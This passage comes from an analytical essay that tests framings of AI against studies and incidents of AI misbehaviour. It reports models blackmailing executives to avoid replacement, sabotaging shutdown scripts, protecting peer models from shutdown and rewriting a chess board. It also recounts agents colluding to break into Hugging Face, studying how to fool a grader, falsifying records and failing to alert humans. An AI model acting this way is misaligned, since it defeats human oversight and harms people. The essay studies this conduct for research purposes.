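The first claim failed because LeCun misjudged what a network can learn from text. People rarely write down that a cup moves with its table, but they write millions of sentences that make sense only if it does. He made the last claim in *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?*, an episode of the *Big Technology Podcast*. He could fairly reply that he was talking about scaling up text prediction alone, without the reinforcement learning that today's models also go through. His criticism of that one training method would then stand,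 but people who used it to predict what language models would soon be able to do would still have been wrong.

LeCun's predictions about the physical world have held up better. By April 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, so machines can drive. But its cars had covered tens of millions of miles by then, whereas a learner who averages 30 miles an hour for 20 hours covers 600. LeCun's record on household robots is harder to judge. The same month, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could put dishes in a sink and tidy bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, though it often made mistakes. It too had needed far more practice than a child. LeCun was right at the time that machines learned such tasks less efficiently than people, but that does not determine whether machines will be able to do them.

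The comparison with a cat goes further than either. It implies that a machine must match simpler animals before it can come near people, because evolution and childhood produce abilities in that order. LeCun knows that computers don't follow this order. He often cites Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation in 1988 that it is easier to make machines match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. But he treats machines' lack of simpler skills as evidence that other human abilities are far off. That follows only if those abilities depend on the simpler skills, and theorem-proving evidently did not.

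A robot that works in a kitchen may well need a cat's grasp of the physical world, but an AI doesn't need it to break into a power company's network. People who are reassured by the comparison with a cat are relying on the human-like framing of abilities, even if, like LeCun, they think machines have quite inhuman motives.

### Whether the forecasts missed because of the framing

Forecasters who weren't particularly skeptical of language models also underestimated them. In Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress by even more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but still predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached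 94 per cent by September.

The pattern of forecasters' errors can show whether they misunderstand machine minds or misjudge the speed of AI progress. Forecasters who picture AI as a kind of person should underestimate it at tasks people find hard, such as mathematics, and overestimate it at tasks people find easy, such as driving. Those who only underestimate the speed of progress should underestimate AI at every task.

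Ajeya Cotra's forecast clearly misjudged the speed of AI progress. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, she predicted the longest horizon METR would report at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median guess to 24 in case progress had sped up. She gave a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, she thought the forecast was much too conservative. If she had assumed a doubling every 3.6 months and kept everything else the same, she would have predicted about 50 hours after a year, close to the working week that METR reported in November. She used METR's own scale, so her picture of what is difficult for AI needed no correction.

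Forecasts can also overestimate the speed of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that in the spring of 2025 there were reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, which was faster than the long-run average of about 210 days but much too slow to reach eight hours by August. Models passed eight hours the following February, about six months later than the optimistic estimate.

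Most of the misses Todd counted also look like errors about pace. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters could make that error whatever they assumed about machine minds. The FrontierMath forecast is harder to classify, since a forecaster could have reached 32 per cent by assuming slow progress or by assuming that research-level problems would be as hard for machines as for people.

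Over a longer period, though, the errors do run in opposite directions. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, and there were none. Many engineers and investors were also too optimistic about self-driving, though less so, perhaps because most adults can drive. Few people in 2019 expected a machine to settle famous open problems in mathematics by 2026. The assumption that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people explains both errors rather well, whereas underestimating the pace of AI would explain only the second.

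## Which framing better predicts harmful behaviour

Forecasts of AI abilities could be scored, but few people wrote down in advance how AI systems would misbehave. The framings still imply different predictions about when a system will misbehave. An assistant that has copied the human fear of death should resist replacement even when nothing else is at stake. One that protects itself only for the sake of its task, like Russell's coffee robot, should stop resisting once the task is safe. LeCun and Zador's argument implies that a system will resist only if someone gave it a goal that requires resistance. People who see AI as an ordinary technology expect its conduct to depend mostly on its instructions and on what it can access.

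### Blackmail in staged tests

Anthropic separated some of these conditions in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as an assistant with access to an invented firm's email. In the main version, as in the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the assistant learned that the firm planned to replace it and that an executive was having an affair. In this version, the firm was also abandoning the goal it had given the assistant. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

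Anthropic then varied the two pressures. When the firm changed direction but kept the assistant, every model sometimes leaked confidential documents to a competitor that shared the model's goal. When the firm planned to replace the assistant with a newer model that had the same goal, some models still did harm to prevent the replacement. When there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, almost all of the models behaved well.

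The leaks fit the coffee robot, because the model had a goal and harmed people who stood in its way. The case of the like-minded successor fits less well, because an assistant that cared only about its assigned goal would have no reason to mind who pursued it. A person might well mind, so this result favours the human-like framing, particularly Bengio's worry that machines will imitate our drive for self-preservation. The result isn't conclusive, because a model may not have believed that its successor would share its goal, or may have reacted to the general theme of a story about a threatened machine.

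Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was in a test. If the model had only been playing along with obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail in the runs where it concluded it was in a test. But Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, and whatever led the model to conclude it was in a test may also have made it more careful.

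Omohundro had made the general prediction in 2008, and Bengio and colleagues had warned about replacement in particular a few months before the study. Neither predicted that models would behave this way in most runs of such a test, or that the rates would differ between models.

The tests are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic said it then knew of no such case in any real deployment. Anthropic also wrote there that the harmful acts came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion, a description that critics later questioned.

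### Interference with shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues describe more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the script to finish the problems.

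The wording of the instructions made a large difference. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's earlier account, describes increasingly firm prompts. One asks the model to please allow the shutdown, and the firmest adds that this takes priority over "literally any other instruction". Firmer wording mostly reduced resistance, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that it raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent.

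Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's test because its instructions were ambiguous, not because it wanted to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the model's reasoning in that test. The model appeared to treat solving the problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the researchers told it plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting. Models also complied every time in simpler tests where shutting down didn't conflict with another instruction.

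These results count against the idea of a copied fear of death, at least for Gemini, because such a fear would not disappear so easily. They are close to what Russell's example implies, since the model resisted only when shutdown would have stopped it from finishing a task. They also partly support LeCun's view, because the goal came from people and a clear instruction overrode it. Grok 4 is harder to reconcile with his view, because even the strictest safeguard that Palisade could put into words didn't work on it.

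Some readers of the DeepMind analysis replied that the original instructions were not very ambiguous. A pupil who hears "do this quiz, but if someone comes for your pen, let them take it" doesn't usually hide the pen. They also pointed out that a task can give a system a reason to resist shutdown whether it comes from a prompt or from training. DeepMind could remove the conflict by rewriting the prompt, but an operator can't remove a goal learned in training that way. A better test would be to train a model to value some outcome, leave that outcome out of the prompt, and see whether the model gives it up when asked to shut down.

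One of Palisade's results fits none of the framings. Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Neither fear of shutdown nor single-minded pursuit of a goal would explain why the instruction's placement matters. A company that puts safety instructions in the system prompt because models are meant to give them priority there could make models less likely to follow them.

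*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) disputes how much such evidence shows. The paper accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but the claim that matters for extinction is the much stronger one that future systems will resist when this would lead to catastrophe. It suggests that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems right about how common resistance was in 2025, but one widely used model like Grok 4 is enough to cause a company problems.

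Results for newer models differ on whether harmful behaviour depends on prompts that stress a goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that, in a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model with which it had a history of friendly exchanges. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said that their prompts did not stress the importance of finishing any task. The article also reports that Google DeepMind, in separate work, found that models' sabotage to preserve themselves fell to almost nothing when researchers removed language about pursuing a goal from the prompts. Companies almost never use such language.

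The coffee robot example does not easily explain why a model would protect a friendly peer, because the robot gains nothing when another machine stays switched on. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers' suggested explanations include patterns learned from human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers, and a general reluctance to harm other agents. Both are human-like motives. They also make shutdown harder in a new way, because an operator who relies on one model to supervise another now has to consider whether the supervisor will protect the model it oversees.

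### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the research on AI scheming is repeating a mistake made in the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes language. Its twelve authors are connected with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had been an enthusiast, then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding collapsed after Terrace published his results.

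Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the work on scheming. The first is that it relies too heavily on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 deceives a worker on the TaskRabbit website into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing on the model's behalf.

Studies also often lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers, and it did, which they took as a warning that models may hide their abilities. The result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. In another, researchers studying cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept, however, that OpenAI's o3 did try to rewrite the board.

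They also complain that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so an alarming story can be taken as evidence. If someone told a model to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, nobody would worry if it wavered between them. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down may be doing much the same thing. Finally, they criticise researchers for describing models as "pretending" or "willing". Playing a gangster well doesn't make an actor violent at home, and a model that can play any role may have no settled self to do the pretending.

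Their criticisms apply directly to the blackmail study. According to its own supplementary material, the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The critics say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously, and they do not conclude that scheming is impossible.

Part of the case has weakened since. Palisade's study covers more than 100,000 trials and varies the instructions systematically, so its evidence is not anecdotal. DeepMind's reanalysis tested a mundane explanation against a worrying one, as Terrace did with Nim, and the mundane explanation fit better for one model. Anthropic did include a control condition with neither a threat nor a conflict.

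The dessert example also ignores the difference in consequences. A model may waver over shutdown for the same reason it wavers over desserts, but an off switch that works only most of the time is dangerous whatever the cause. The analogy with actors holds only while the model's actions have no real effects. An agent that plays a burglar with access to real computers will break into them. Summerfield and colleagues were right that a staged test can't measure how often models misbehave in the world. To learn that, researchers needed cases of misbehaviour that nobody had staged.

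### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 later attacked Hugging Face. The attackers were a small share of all the agents, but they included more than 90 per cent of those active on this message board when the attack began to spread.

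Many of the tasks had no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with a larger budget for reasoning were also more likely to join.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task, so they had no need to steal answers. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not earned, so they set out to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining and found that 97 expressed interest in information about the grader or access to it. For about 60, this seemed to be the main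 motive. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another, which had first found the stolen credentials, vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and no agent told one.

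Some agents also risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. When one agent wanted to keep its remaining budget, another pressed it to honour its commitment because the result could save hundreds. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents pressured each other "in a very human way".

METR's evidence has limits that Summerfield and colleagues would recognise. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the agents' motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The same model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and its descriptions of what the agents had done tended to be favourable to them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. Critics in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation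 of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that this gave OpenAI too much control for the investigation to count as independent. However, the agents' behaviour does support the conclusion about their motives. They kept working for days after they had the answers, which makes little sense if answers were all they wanted.

Cotra has worked on AI takeover for years and still got much of this wrong beforehand. She had assumed a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answer keys, and did not expect the scale, the self-sacrifice or the attempts to falsify records. Other readers said the outline was familiar, with capable agents pursuing a dull goal by ruthless means, but they could not have predicted the details. Cotra now judges that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, because such agents could soon maintain a hidden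 operation inside the company that built them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who blamed weak controls, drew a much calmer conclusion from the same events.

### What would separate the explanations

LeCun told Forlini in October that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. Constantin quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable.

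He is right about the sandboxes, and OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its containment. But flaws in the sandboxes explain only how the agents got out, not why they looked for a way out. His claim about what the agents were asked to do conflicts with METR's account. According to METR, they were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get round it.

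LeCun may also be right in another sense. OpenAI found that training had rewarded this sort of behaviour. In one case, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a certain time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and got its reward. Such probing became more common over the training run. OpenAI had also trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to improvised channels. Nobody explicitly told the agents to break the rules, but training rewarded them for succeeding, sometimes when they had broken the rules to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares would say this gave the agents a goal that nobody had chosen.

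In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran agents on the same kind of task with the instructions and software its customers use. The agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This supports the explanation that stresses instructions and controls, and it makes a fixed drive to break out unlikely. The result doesn't show how agents would behave if they had a stronger reason to ignore the instructions.

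Testing agents in a sandbox with no holes could settle LeCun's point about sandboxes. If the agents still spend their time searching for a hole, better sandboxes will prevent the damage but leave the tendency in place. To check the role of reward, OpenAI could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and penalise only one for succeeding by going out of bounds. If the penalised copy also stopped probing on new tasks, reward would be the main cause. If both copies still formed alliances and appealed to honour, researchers would have to look for the cause in the human text the model was trained on.

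The self-sacrifice needs a separate test, because many of the agents that volunteered believed the grader would fail them anyway. One reasoned that its own prospects were "already near zero". Even an agent that wanted only its own score would have little to lose at that point. Researchers could ask for the same sacrifice from agents that expect to pass, and vary whether the beneficiaries are other agents, people or simple programs. Human-like loyalty should persist when the agent has something real to lose, and should depend on who needs help.

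The agents also seem to have been more concerned with deceiving the grader than with deceiving humans. About 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, mostly in small trials meant to fool the grader. METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Schemers with a long-term plan of the kind Carlsmith describes would have worried about the humans first.

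Outsiders can't run most of these experiments because OpenAI has closed off access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the attack. METR had already proposed in July that companies make it routine to log such incidents and to investigate, in the most serious ones, which motives were involved and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

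### Cheating

The agents' interest in the grader was an extreme case of reward hacking, a common fault in which a system earns its reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI was writing about it a decade ago. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated despite being aware that this went against users' intentions.

Rates differ widely between models. In the chess study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games and DeepSeek-R1 in 8 per cent. Both models are now old, so the size of the gap is more informative than either rate.

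All the framings are consistent with cheating. People cheat in exams, and training a machine to maximise a score doesn't teach it to follow rules that the score leaves out. But none of the framings predicts that one model would cheat about nine times as often as another. If those rates carried over to ordinary work, an agent given a thousand tasks might cheat on about 80 or about 740 of them, depending on the model, and an employer couldn't work out which from a general theory of what AI is.

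The gap does suggest that human text and reinforcement learning don't by themselves determine how often a model cheats, since both models had been trained on both. The behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards may matter more. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in the version history of software. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its version's outputs with those of a hidden original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the library and earned the reward. OpenAI adds that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts in training.

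### Teams that leave problems to someone else

None of the agents on the message board alerted a human. One that found exposed credentials considered reporting them but decided that this wasn't its task. Psychologists call the same failing in people diffusion of responsibility. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané arranged for people to overhear what sounded like a stranger having a seizure. Of those who thought that nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought that four others could hear it too.

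Even though the agents could talk to one another, some did not report problems to a human. Some treated the message board as an authority, and one that saw a private key in the logs used the board to call for urgent containment instead of telling a human. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one. METR studied only agents that used the board, so its findings can't show whether an agent working alone would have reported more. To test this directly, researchers could tell some agents that no other agent had noticed a problem, and tell others that four more had noticed it.

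The human-like framing is still useful here. Someone who knew only about people could have guessed that agents in a crowd would leave problems to one another. They could also borrow a remedy from hospitals and building sites, which put a named person in charge of safety. The alien framing explains the behaviour differently, because an agent that only maximises its score gains nothing by reporting the others. The view of AI as a social technology also helps, because it draws attention to how an organisation divides up work.

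Comparing AI agents with people can still make a large team seem safer than it is. If five bystanders each have a 31 per cent chance of helping and decide independently, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will help. Five copies of one model don't decide independently. If the same consideration persuades all of them that a problem belongs to someone else, the chance that anyone acts could stay close to 31 per cent. METR also noticed that agents at Hugging Face immediately understood messages that seemed far too cryptic for a stranger, perhaps because the same model wrote and read them. Being copies of one model, which no human team is, makes cooperation easier and dissent rarer.

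### The behaviours compared

The table compares each kind of behaviour with what the framings predicted. It uses the version of the alien framing that predicts goals nobody chose, because LeCun and Zador's version predicts that most of this behaviour won't occur unless people ask for it.

| Behaviour | Human-like framing | Alien framing | AI as a technology | Predicted beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
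| Blackmail to avoid replacement | Fits, even when the successor shares the goal | Fits when the assigned goal is at risk | Fits the pressure built into the test | In outline |
| Sabotaging shutdown during a task | Fits poorly, since resistance fades with the conflict | Fits well | Fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Grok 4 | Yes, by Omohundro and Russell |
| Protecting another model | Fits well | Fits poorly | Gives little guidance | No well-known forecast |
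| The attack on Hugging Face | Fits the peer pressure and loyalty | Fits the fixation on the grader | Fits the weak controls and the effect of instructions | In outline, not in detail |
| Cheating on tasks | Fits, but does not explain the rates | Fits, but does not explain the rates | Fits the differences between developers' products | Yes, for a decade or more |
| Leaving problems unreported in a group | Fits | Fits, since reporting earns no score | Fits | Research on people pointed to it |

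Most of the good matches between framing and behaviour came after the behaviour was observed, when it is easy to find a framing that fits. The shutdown result is the most impressive match, because Russell described the behaviour and the reason for it in 2019, before any model was capable of it.

### Harms that hardly depend on the framing

Some of the worst uses of AI don't require the AI to have a motive. OpenAI expects attackers to copy what its agents did at Hugging Face and to use groups of agents against targets they choose. It calls this a credible near-term threat and expects such attacks to be more sophisticated than the one in July. In the calculation that multiplies the chances of ability, attempt and failure to stop, the chance of an attempt then depends on criminals and governments, whose motives are familiar.

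Obedience does not prevent this kind of harm. An agent that has no drives of its own and follows instructions perfectly would be ideal for theft, fraud or disinformation. LeCun and Zador never claimed otherwise, since they expected armies to use AI as a weapon. A machine's character matters only a little here, because an assistant with something like a conscience might refuse to help, but a thief with a downloadable model can try to train it not to refuse.

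An accident, such as a model misreading a medical record, does the same damage whether the model's reasoning is human-like or alien, so the hospital needs someone to check the record in either case.
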